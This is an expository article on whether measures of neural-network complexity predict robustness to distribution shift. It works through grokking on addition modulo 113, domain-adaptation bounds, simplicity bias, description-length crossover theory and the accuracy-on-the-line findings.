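# Model complexity and robustness to distribution shift, in generalising and memorising circuits

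## What the question asks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training feeds it examples, each an input with its correct answer (the label), and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a score of how wrong the outputs are. The examples come from a particular source, such as one hospital's patients or one website's photographs. Statisticians describe such a source by a probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of input and label.

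Once in use, the network often receives inputs from a different source than its training data. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) mention recommender systems that are trained on users in the United States and then used in other countries, where tastes differ. They write the training distribution as $P_{tr}(X,Y)$ and the distribution in use as $P_{te}(X,Y)$, where X is the input and Y is the label. A distribution shift occurs when the two differ. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

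Training leaves a model's behaviour after a distribution shift largely undetermined, because infinitely many functions fit the same examples but differ on other inputs. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from this problem and includes the question of whether measures of a model's complexity can predict later changes in its capability or honesty. Such work draws on the old principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts. If some measure of complexity showed which of two equally accurate networks would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, engineers could check it before anything went wrong.

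The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but generalise differently, because they compute their outputs in essentially different ways. A network may work out its answers by a general rule, store them, or do something in between. A related question is whether a network that uses a general rule handles unfamiliar inputs better than one that stores its answers.

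Many people's intuition is that simpler circuits are more robust. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable computation. The forum post *interpreting complexity* describes simple circuits as a few parts put together in a simple way, so that small disturbances do little harm, and complex circuits as precise arrangements that small disturbances easily degrade. But these are disturbances to the circuit's own parts, so the claim that simpler circuits also cope better with unusual inputs needs separate evidence.

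### Kinds of distribution shift

The simplest shift, usually called covariate shift, changes how often different inputs appear but not their correct labels. $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

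In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes instead. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a hospital revising its treatment protocols, so that the same patient features can lead to a different outcome. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions a negative word that becomes slang for something good. After such a change, both a rule learned perfectly from the old data and an answer memorised from it are wrong.

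A broken spurious correlation is subtler. A feature predicts the label throughout training for no good reason, the network comes to rely on it, and then the feature stops predicting the label. Such a feature is called a shortcut. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, retells the standard example of a video-game agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, which nobody could distinguish from going to the coin until the coin moved. Strictly, this is a covariate shift, because the correct play for any given screen never changed. It has a separate name because it harms only networks that rely on the shortcut. If every training environment contains the same shortcut, nobody can tell from the data that the feature is unstable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, illustrates this with a toy model.

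New combinations of known parts make another kind. Suppose a network has practised "reverse the list, then sort it" and "sort the list, then double each number", and a user asks it to reverse and then double. Every operation is familiar; the pairing is new. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P_{test} \parallel P_{train}) = \sum_i P_{test}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{test}(i)}{P_{train}(i)},$$

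once for how often each operation appears in each position and once for how often each pair of operations appears side by side. The divergence is zero when the frequencies match. It becomes infinite if the test contains a pairing that training never did, which is a fair warning that frequencies alone cannot describe what happens there.

The last kind of shift is adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an input chosen to cause an error. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) included attacks in which no pixel's value could change by more than 2/255 of its range. The attacker uses the slope of the model's loss to find the most damaging change within that limit, so this shift, unlike a change from day to night, depends on the model under attack.

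Real shifts mix these kinds, and no network can withstand every possible shift, because some would make the labels arbitrary. Robustness to one kind also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial image changes transferred little or not at all to shifts in unmodified photographs. A claim that a model is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the shift.

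### Measuring robustness

Robustness is how well performance holds up under a specified shift. The simplest measure is OOD accuracy, the share of shifted inputs that the model gets right. Another is the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. The two measures can rank models differently. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while a second scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

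Neither verdict is quite satisfactory. The second model's extra point may only reflect that it is a better classifier overall. The gap favours bad models, because a model that guesses at random does no worse after the shift.

Taori and colleagues therefore proposed effective robustness, the OOD accuracy a model achieves beyond what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{OOD}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{ID}(f)).$$

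Here $\beta$ is a baseline that predicts a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. If the baseline predicts 70% for a model and the model gets 74%, its effective robustness is 4 percentage points.

To obtain $\beta$, the researchers plotted OOD against ID accuracy for 78 image classifiers and fitted a line. The classifiers were all trained on the standard photograph collection ImageNet, without any special treatment for robustness. The line fits best after the accuracies are rescaled by the logit function, $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$ for an accuracy $\alpha$, as *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) explains. The rescaling stretches the top of the range, so going from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. This is reasonable, since the first step halves the errors and the second removes a tenth of them.

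If simpler models in a set have higher OOD accuracy, this might be only because they are also more accurate in distribution. In that case, the complexity measure adds no information beyond an ordinary in-distribution test. Effective robustness controls for this by measuring how far a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

Effective robustness depends on which models form the baseline and which test counts as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses this problem, which arises because ImageNet is not in-distribution for a model trained on a different photograph collection. A model can also gain effective robustness while becoming less accurate on shifted data. On one test made from video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial perturbations averaged 6.7 points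 of effective robustness, yet the ResNet-50 versions (a common image network) were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training. This is why the advice is to look at OOD accuracy as well.

### Quantities called complexity

Researchers attach the word "complexity" to at least six quantities:

- Parameter count: the number of adjustable weights in the network.
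- Weight norm: the overall size of the weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares.
- Description length: the number of bits needed to specify the model, or the model together with the labels it must predict.
- Sharpness: how fast the loss rises when the weights are perturbed; the opposite of flatness.
- Local learning coefficient (LLC): how fast the volume of almost equally good nearby weights shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens; lower means simpler.
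- Effective dimension: the number of directions in which a set of the network's internal feature vectors varies appreciably.

Measures of complexity can give conflicting results for the same model. The blog post *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* gives the example of two networks, one whose weights are all 10 and another whose weights are all 1. The first has ten times the weight norm of the second, but a single number describes the weights of either. Parameter count stays the same throughout training, so it cannot reflect anything the network learns.

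Levine gives an example that can be checked by hand. A model with one parameter w and loss $w^2$ has a learning coefficient of 1/2. A model with two parameters and loss $a^2b^2$ is twice as complex by parameter count, but its learning coefficient is also 1/2. This is because the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so many settings have near-zero loss.

Measures of complexity can also disagree about trained networks. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) introduced another measure, the linear mapping number, which roughly counts the different linear functions a network applies across its inputs. The paper tracked this number while a small network learned exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network switched from one solution that generalises to another, and the switch was visible in the linear mapping number but not in the weight norm.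 So "simpler networks are more robust" is a different claim for each measure of complexity, and evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others.

### Addition modulo 113

Researchers often use a small task to study the contrast between learning a rule and storing answers. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the pairs (3,831) and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late rise known as grokking.

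*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah et al., 2023) describes the change as competition between two kinds of circuit in one network. Memorising circuits store the answers to particular training examples, while generalising circuits compute answers using a rule that also works on examples outside the training set. In this task, the rule turns numbers into rotations around a circle.

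Counting bits shows why the two circuits should differ in complexity. Storing one of 113 possible answers takes $\log_2 113$, or about 6.8 bits, so a lookup table for 3,831 training pairs needs about 26,000 bits for its answers alone. The table grows in proportion to the training data, reaching about 87,000 bits for the full grid, while the instruction "add, and subtract 113 if the result is over 112" stays the same length however many pairs it covers. With only five training pairs, the table would be simpler than the rule, because its answers take 34 bits and hardly any rule is that short.

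These figures describe an ideal table and an ideal rule. A network spreads both over thousands of weights, where their complexity depends on the measure used. The parameter count does not change when a network goes from memorising to generalising, but the weight norm fell to a median of 0.42 of its earlier value in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which tested addition modulo 113 and a similar division task. The norm is still an imperfect guide. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites work by Golechha in which grokking occurs outside the range of norms that earlier research had linked it to.

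### Surprising inputs

An input can be surprising, meaning improbable under the training distribution, for different reasons. Some inputs are merely rare. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that fails on boundary cases, such as zero denominators, because few of its training proofs contained any. The tool could in principle have learned from those few.

Other inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution, meaning they have zero probability under it. If every pair containing 57 were left out of the addition task, (57, 3) would be such an input. Nanda and colleagues' networks receive each number as a separate symbol with no built-in order, so the network could not learn where 57 belongs from that training, and even a perfect rule for the other 112 numbers would not help. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also points out that the usual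 way of measuring a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is ill-defined when the training and test inputs do not share the same support, because there is no old relation to compare with the new one for an input that training could never produce.

Storing individual examples helps with exceptions to the general rule, where the input may look ordinary but the label is unexpected, because a network that had only the rule would get every true exception wrong. *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) measures memorisation with a score due to Vitaly Feldman, which is the probability that a trained model labels an example correctly when the example was in the training set, minus the probability when it was not. If networks give a mislabelled photograph its assigned label every time after training on it and 5% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.95. The score is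 high because the networks could not work out the label from the rest of the data. In the paper's experiments, the examples that bigger networks memorised more were particularly ambiguous or mislabelled ones.

The unseen pairs in the addition task belong to none of these groups. An explainer by Google's PAIR research group describes the usual procedure, using addition modulo 67 as its example, in which all the pairs are divided at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets therefore come from the same distribution, so a high test score shows ID generalisation but not robustness to any shift. It does rule out a bare lookup table, which would have to guess on unseen pairs and would be right about once in 113 tries.

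Suppose that training used only pairs whose sum is below 113. Ordinary addition and addition modulo 113 would then fit every training example and every held-out pair from the same region equally well. Both are general rules and far shorter than a table. To find out which one the network had learned, we would have to test it on a pair outside that region, such as 100 and 50.

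## The shortest rule that fits the data

Ordinary addition and addition modulo 113 both fit every sum below 113, but ordinary addition is the shorter rule because it has no instruction to subtract 113. A preference for the shorter rule therefore picks the right one only if the training pairs come from ordinary addition. So whether simplicity helps on unfamiliar inputs depends on how the true rule compares in length with the other rules that fit.

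Statistical learning theory gives a general reason to prefer simplicity, but only for test inputs from the training distribution. Its standard bounds apply to a whole class of classifiers, such as every possible setting of one network's weights. With high probability, a classifier's error rate on new inputs exceeds its training error by no more than a margin that grows with the capacity of the class and shrinks as the training set grows. A common measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Classifiers that answer 1 below some threshold on a line and 0 above it have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1.

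### What the classical bounds leave out

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extended this kind of bound to a classifier that learns in one domain, the source, and works in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to serve a new user. For a classifier $h$ from a class $H$, with error rate $\varepsilon_S(h)$ in the source and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ in the target, they proved that

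$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda.$$

The distance between the two domains, $d_{H\Delta H}$, is based on how often two classifiers from $H$ disagree. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $H$, between their rate of disagreement on source inputs and their rate on target inputs. The best joint error, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in $H$ achieves.

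To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the best joint error. On target inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on target inputs exceeds their rate on source inputs by at most half the distance. On source inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. If a spam filter errs on 2% of source email, half the distance is 10 percentage points and the best joint error is 3 points, the filter's error rate for the new user is at most 15%.

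Complexity enters when someone has to estimate these quantities from data. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the distance from $m$ unlabelled inputs per domain, which adds

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the bound, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $1-\delta$ is the probability with which the bound holds. With 100,000 inputs from each domain and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 0.20 for a VC dimension of 10 and 0.07 for a VC dimension of 1. In a lecture on the subject, Tian (2024) gives a related bound that includes the cost of choosing a classifier from $n$ labelled source examples, $2C\sqrt{VC(H)/n}$, with $C$ a constant. Quadrupling the training set halves that cost. It does nothing to the terms for the change in the inputs and the change in their labels.

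A simpler class therefore needs less data for estimation, but the distance and the best joint error, $\lambda$, remain even with unlimited data. A smaller class can reduce the distance because it contains fewer pairs of classifiers that could disagree, but $\lambda$ can only stay the same or rise because there are fewer candidates for the best joint classifier. An engineer can't use the bound to choose between two trained networks with the same design and equal source errors, because it is the same for both.

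A tighter proof could not remove the two remaining terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that without labelled target data or some further assumption, no algorithm can guarantee success unless the distance and the best joint error are both small. In one of their examples, closely spaced points on a line alternate between the source, where every label is 0, and the target, where every label is 1. No point has two labels, so this counts as a covariate shift. The distance between the domains shrinks as the points get closer together, but the threshold classifier that outputs 0 everywhere is still right about every source point and wrong about every target point. The class of thresholds has a VC dimension of 1, so low capacity does not prevent the failure here.

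### When the true rule is the simplest

In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) add the assumption that the true rule is the simplest of all the rules that fit the source data. They started with an image generator that draws circles. The circles were blue or red, large or small, and on a light or dark background, which makes eight combinations. After training on 50,000 images from each of four combinations, the generator drew accurate pictures of the other four.

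To study this in a simpler setting, they replaced the eight combinations with the eight corners of a cube, whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. A small network had to learn the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. It was trained on 400 points scattered around (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). With good starting weights and enough training, the network also copied its input correctly around the four corners left out of the training data.

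Many other functions fit those 400 points equally well. To find some, the researchers trained other networks on 400 ordinary points around the familiar corners plus 400 points around the unfamiliar corners with altered outputs. In 80 runs, they moved the outputs for each unfamiliar corner to a random place. In 20 runs, they sent each unfamiliar corner to a randomly chosen corner of the cube. In a last group, they blended the identity map, in varying proportions, with a map that swaps 0s and 1s. They measured complexity as the sum of the squares of all the weights and biases (constants added inside a layer). The network trained only on the familiar corners had a much smaller sum than the others.

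Geometry helps to explain this result. An affine map is a linear map plus a constant, and in three dimensions its values at four points that do not lie in one plane determine it. The identity is therefore the only affine map that fits the four familiar corners. Any other map that fits them must bend somewhere between the familiar and unfamiliar corners, and bends generally require more weight. The task's setup therefore makes the intended rule the simplest one, which is not true of tasks in general.

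The experiment also does not show whether weight norm can rank networks from ordinary training. The rivals learned their behaviour from 400 extra points with altered outputs, which a normal training run would not contain. A direct test would train many networks on the four familiar corners alone, with different starting weights and settings, and check whether those with smaller norms made smaller errors at the other four corners.

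In the theorem that goes with the experiment, $R(\beta)$ is the complexity of a model with parameters $\beta$, and $B_S$ is the set of parameter settings that achieve the lowest possible expected loss in the source. The assumption is that the true parameters are

$$\beta^* = \arg\min_{\beta \in B_S} R(\beta).$$

The learner minimises its training loss plus a multiple of $R(\beta)$. Suppose first that every other setting in $B_S$ is more complex than the truth by at least some fixed gap. Then the learner's error in the target, beyond what the true model would make, shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ training examples. Without a fixed gap, Ge and colleagues require settings that are almost as simple as the truth to be close to it as well:

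$$\lVert\beta_0-\beta^*\rVert \le \left(R(\beta_0)-R(\beta^*)\right)^{\tau}.$$

The error then shrinks like $1/n^{1-2/(3\tau)}$, which is $1/n^{2/3}$ when $\tau = 2$. The theorem covers covariate shift and models with fewer parameters than training examples, so it does not apply to many modern networks.

The theorem establishes how quickly a learner can find the simplest rule that fits the data. The claim that this rule is also the true one is an assumption that source data cannot confirm. This assumption fails for modular addition when the training data contains only sums below 113.

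### When a shortcut is simpler

The assumption also fails whenever a shortcut is simpler than the intended rule, and neural networks are prone to use simple features, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) cite Shah and others (2020) for the view that this bias is a key reason networks break down under distribution shift.

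Addepalli and colleagues trained an image network to tell handwritten 1s from 5s. In the training images, the 1s came with shades of red and the 5s with shades of green. In the shifted test, the colours were random. The network scored 99.9% in distribution and 59.1% after the shift, where guessing would score 50%.

The network's last layer before the output computed 32 features. Of these, 26 tracked the colour with a correlation above 90%, and only 4 tracked the shape, even though shape predicted the label better. The researchers argue that this duplication is itself harmful. Suppose that two properties of the input are equally informative, but the network holds $d$ copies of one and one copy of the other. A classifier that separates the two labels by the widest possible margin gives every copy the same weight, $2/(d+1)$, so the duplicated property has $d$ times the influence of the other.

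They then retrained only the output layer, with a penalty that forced the output to keep enough information to reconstruct all 32 features. Accuracy on randomly coloured digits rose to 64.9%, while in-distribution accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The network had evidently learned something about shape that its original output layer was underusing. But 64.9% is still far below 99.9%, so reweighting the existing features recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

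### Counting the cost in bits

So far, the simpler rule has been the robust one for the cube and the shortcut for the coloured digits. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains both outcomes with one theory, in which the outcome depends on the amount of training data. The theory is based on the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that lets you write the data down in the fewest bits.

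Imagine sending the labels of a training set to someone who already has the inputs. You could first send a model and then send whatever extra information the receiver needs to correct the model's predictions. This is called a two-part code. If the model gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, about 0.014 bits at 99% and 6.6 bits at 1%. The total length for a data set $D$ is

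$$J(p,D) = L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model itself. On average, then, the total is a fixed cost plus a cost per example multiplied by $N$, the number of training examples. Plotted against $N$, each candidate model is a straight line. A simple model starts low, and an accurate model rises slowly.

Marty and colleagues consider data from a mixture of environments, such as several hospitals, whose proportions change after training. They compare three candidate rules. The shortcut uses a simple feature that predicts the label because one environment dominates the data. The robust rule uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The environment-specific rule, which they call Bayes-optimal, identifies which environment an input comes from and uses every feature that is predictive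 there. This rule is the most accurate on the training distribution and the longest to describe. It can fail in an environment that was not in the training data.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the shortcut costs 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per label, the robust rule 1,000 bits and 0.2 per label, and the environment-specific rule 10,000 bits and 0.1 per label. The totals in bits are then:

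| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 10,100 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,100 | 41,000 | 30,000 |

The shortcut and the robust rule have the same total length at 3,000 examples, where $100 + 0.5N = 1{,}000 + 0.2N$. The robust rule and the environment-specific rule have the same total length at 90,000, where $1{,}000 + 0.2N = 10{,}000 + 0.1N$. The robust rule has the shortest total only between those sizes, which Marty and colleagues call $N_{min}$ and $N_{max}$. The critical dataset size, at which memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient, is a similar crossover.

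The range depends on these numbers. If the shortcut predicted better and needed only 0.3 bits per label, the robust rule would need 9,000 examples to overtake it. More varied training environments make the shortcut less reliable, which raises its bits per label and lets the robust rule overtake it with fewer examples. If the environment-specific rule took only 1,300 bits to describe, all three lines would cross at 3,000 examples and the robust rule would never have the shortest total on its own.

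So a preference for short descriptions can either help or harm robustness. Below 3,000 examples, this preference keeps the model on the shortcut, but between 3,000 and 90,000 it keeps the model from adopting the environment-specific rule. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can therefore sometimes protect robustness. But an engineer would need to know roughly where $N_{min}$ and $N_{max}$ lie to use this advice, which requires knowing which features are unreliable.

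### Measuring description length

There is no practical way to compute the shortest possible description of a neural network. Marty and colleagues use prequential coding instead, which never sends the model at all. The sender and the receiver agree on a training procedure and start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits the first label, both sides train on it, and the updated network predicts the second label, which makes that label cheaper to send. They repeat this through the data set. The total, the prequential code length, is

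$$L_{preq} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the network after training on the first $i-1$ examples. By the end the receiver can train the final network $p_N$ at no extra cost, so the bits must have paid for both the labels and the network. Subtracting what the labels would have cost with the final network from the start leaves an estimate for the network alone:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right].$$

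The description length is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of loss against training examples. Suppose a network has a loss of 1 bit per label for its first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 400 and 0.1 bits from then on. Subtracting the final 0.1 bits from each earlier loss gives a description length of 100 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.4 = 250 bits. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

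The result depends on the network being trained. A network whose architecture suits the task, or that has already trained on related data, will learn the rule faster and so give it a shorter description. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one way pretraining could help, since it shortens the description of the robust rule before training on the task begins. But pretraining might also shorten the description of a shortcut or an environment-specific rule, in which case it could make the network either more or less robust.

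Retraining a network after every example would be far too slow, so the researchers retrain only at exponentially growing dataset sizes and use each network to encode the next block of labels. Each point on the learning curve still requires training a network from scratch, so they use only small networks and simple images.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

The test task was to say whether a handwritten digit is below 5. Each image came from one of two environments and had three features. The first was the digit's shape. The second was its colour. In one environment green went with digits below 5 and red with the rest, and in the other the colours were reversed. The third was a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels down the right-hand edge, drawn from a bank of $K$ patterns used only in that image's environment.

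The watermark identifies the environment but carries no information about the digit on its own. The environment determines how the colour relates to the label, so the watermark and colour together give the label exactly. To use this environment-specific rule, the network has to memorise which environment each of the $2K$ patterns belongs to. The researchers could therefore make the rule longer or shorter by changing $K$.

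The researchers set up two scenarios. In scenario A, there was no informative watermark and one environment supplied three quarters of the data, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time, while shape predicted it perfectly. Under the theory, networks should rely on colour when the training set is small and on shape when it is larger. In scenario B, the environments were balanced, which made colour useless without the watermark. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy, and gave each environment a bank of 50 watermarks. Here the networks should rely on shape at intermediate training set sizes, then switch to the watermark once there is enough data.

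Marty and colleagues trained networks on data sets in which they had shuffled every feature except the one of interest. The learning curves gave each rule's description length, and the losses on ordinary test data gave the code length per label under that rule. Separately, they trained networks on the complete images at many dataset sizes. They measured each network's reliance on a feature by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording how far accuracy dropped.

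The networks switched features where the theory predicted. In scenario B, their reliance on shape rose, peaked at intermediate sizes and then fell as they relied more on the watermark. The change was more gradual than predicted because real networks can mix features, while the theory allows only one at a time.

The researchers then varied the task. Networks stopped using colour sooner when noise was added to it, and switched from shape to the watermark sooner when noise was added to the shape. Having more watermarks per bank delayed that second switch. Across all these settings, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, and most of the points lay close to the line on which the two are equal.

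This is good evidence for the theory on a small scale. Part of the agreement is to be expected, because the prediction uses learning curves from the same kind of network whose behaviour it predicts. But the test isn't circular, because each curve came from one feature in isolation, while the switching points came from networks that had all the features at once. The larger limitation is that the networks had only two hidden layers and the features were cleanly separable, which features in natural images and text often aren't. The correlation also concerns only when networks switch features. Nobody has yet used this method to show that, among networks trained on the same data, the one with the shorter description does better after a shift.

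### Shifts in simple and complex features

A simple feature may also be a legitimate part of the rule. The network should then use it, but its predictions may get worse when the feature starts taking unusual values. In *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023) found that networks are more robust to shifts in simple features than to shifts in complex ones.

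Their theory concerns a quantity that is the sum of two parts, $f(s) + g(c)$, where $s$ is a simple feature and $c$ a complex one. Let $\nu_{sc}$ be the largest factor by which the shift makes any set of combinations of $s$ and $c$ more probable, and $\nu_c$ the same factor for $c$ alone. If $E$ is the model's excess error on the training distribution, the usual argument says that its error after the shift is at most $\nu_{sc}E$. Simchowitz and colleagues separate out $E_f$, the error in the simple part, and obtain

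$$E_{test} \le 2\left(\nu_{sc}\,E_f + \nu_c\,E\right).$$

They also prove that a model can learn the simple part accurately while the complex part is still rough, which makes $E_f$ much smaller than $E$. Suppose the shift makes some combinations 50 times more common but no value of $c$ more than twice as common, and the errors are $E = 0.01$ and $E_f = 0.0005$. The usual bound is then 0.5, and theirs is 0.09.

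In their experiments, one feature counts as simpler than another if networks predict it, or solve a comparable task with it, more accurately without a shift. In one data set, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with either water or land in the background. The background is the simpler feature. Accuracy fell less when the researchers changed the proportions of the backgrounds than when they changed the proportions of the birds. They got similar results with photographs of faces, where baldness was simpler than having big lips, and with a simulated robot arm pushing an object, where the object's mass was simpler than the damping of the arm's joints.

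This can still be consistent with the coloured digits, where a change in the simplest feature did the most damage, because the bound multiplies the size of the shift by the error that remains in the simple part. A network that has mistaken colour for a cause of the label has a large error there, as in scenario A below $N_{min}$. The theorem also assumes that the average answer for any given combination of features stays the same after the shift. The definition of simplicity makes the finding less surprising, since networks learn simple features well without a shift and so have less error on them for the shift to magnify.

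### More data when the relation itself changes

When the relation between input and label changes, more training data can make a model worse. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn worked out exactly when this happens for ridge regression, which fits a linear rule while penalising large weights. In training, the label is a weighted sum of the input features plus noise, with weight vector $\beta$. The shift changes the weight vector to $\tilde\beta$. Two numbers describe the change: $\kappa$, the length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by the length of $\beta$, and $\theta$, the angle between them.

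With no data at all, ridge regression sets every weight to zero and predicts zero for every input. Its error after the shift is $\kappa^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2$, when the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. With unlimited data it learns $\beta$ perfectly, and its error is $(1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta + \kappa^2)\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. Comparing the two shows that data help only if

$$\kappa\cos\theta > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

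If the weights keep their length but rotate by more than 60 degrees, or keep their direction but shrink to less than half their length, the empty model, which has seen no data, does better than the fully trained one. When the weights shrink to 0.4 of their old length, the error is 0.16 for the empty model and 0.36 for the fully trained one, in units of $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$. The empty model is as simple as a model can be, but it does better because it never learned the old rule, not because it found the right one.

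A model needs less data to learn features that vary a lot, so it tends to learn them before features that vary little. If the shift changes only the effect of the features that vary little, error after the shift can fall at first, then rise once the model has enough data to learn them. This resembles scenario B, where the networks began to use the watermarks only when data were plentiful. If the shift affects the features that vary a lot, error after the shift rises early, and more data can then undo part of the increase.

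Nguyen and colleagues tested the result on transformers that had learned to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. When the final question followed a sufficiently different rule from the examples, more examples increased the transformer's error, in good agreement with the formula. They also trained simple classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images of digits or clothing. They split each test image into components, ordered by how much the images vary along them, and shuffled the low-variance components between images so that these components no longer matched the labels. When only a few components were left unshuffled, the classifiers trained on more images were less accurate.

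## The number of parameters

The number of parameters is the easiest measure of complexity to obtain, because the designer sets it before training. Larger networks often do better on shifted data, but calling them more robust can mean that they have higher OOD accuracy, a smaller gap between ID and OOD accuracy, or higher effective robustness. A larger model can have the first two without the third.

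Suppose a distribution shift halves every model's odds of being right, regardless of the model's size. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so the shift reduces its odds to 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 42.9% | 17.1 points | 0 |
| Medium | 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 points | 0 |
| Large | 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 points | 0 |

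The large model has more than twice the OOD accuracy of the small one, and its gap between ID and OOD accuracy is about a quarter as large. Its effective robustness is still zero, because the three models lie on a straight line on logit axes, and its ID accuracy therefore predicts its OOD accuracy exactly.

### Accuracy on the line

Large comparisons of image classifiers around 2020 showed a similar pattern. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that changing the architecture had little effect on OOD accuracy beyond what the change in ID accuracy predicted. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and logistic regression to modern neural networks. For each shift, they fitted a line to the rescaled accuracies, much as Taori and colleagues had done, and reported $R^2$,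 the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

Many of the fits were nearly perfect. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, $R^2$ was 0.997 on a newer set built the same way. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it was 0.984, even though the shifted test used images from later years and counted only each model's worst region.

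Miller and colleagues also varied the size of the models within each family, along with their regularisation and optimiser settings. The models' ID and OOD accuracy changed but stayed on the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, had the same effect. So on these shifts a larger model had higher OOD accuracy only to the extent that it had higher ID accuracy.

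More varied training data sometimes moved a model off the line. In Taori and colleagues' tests, an image network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 had 2.1 points of effective robustness. More data alone was not enough, since another network trained on 300 million images scored −0.23 points.

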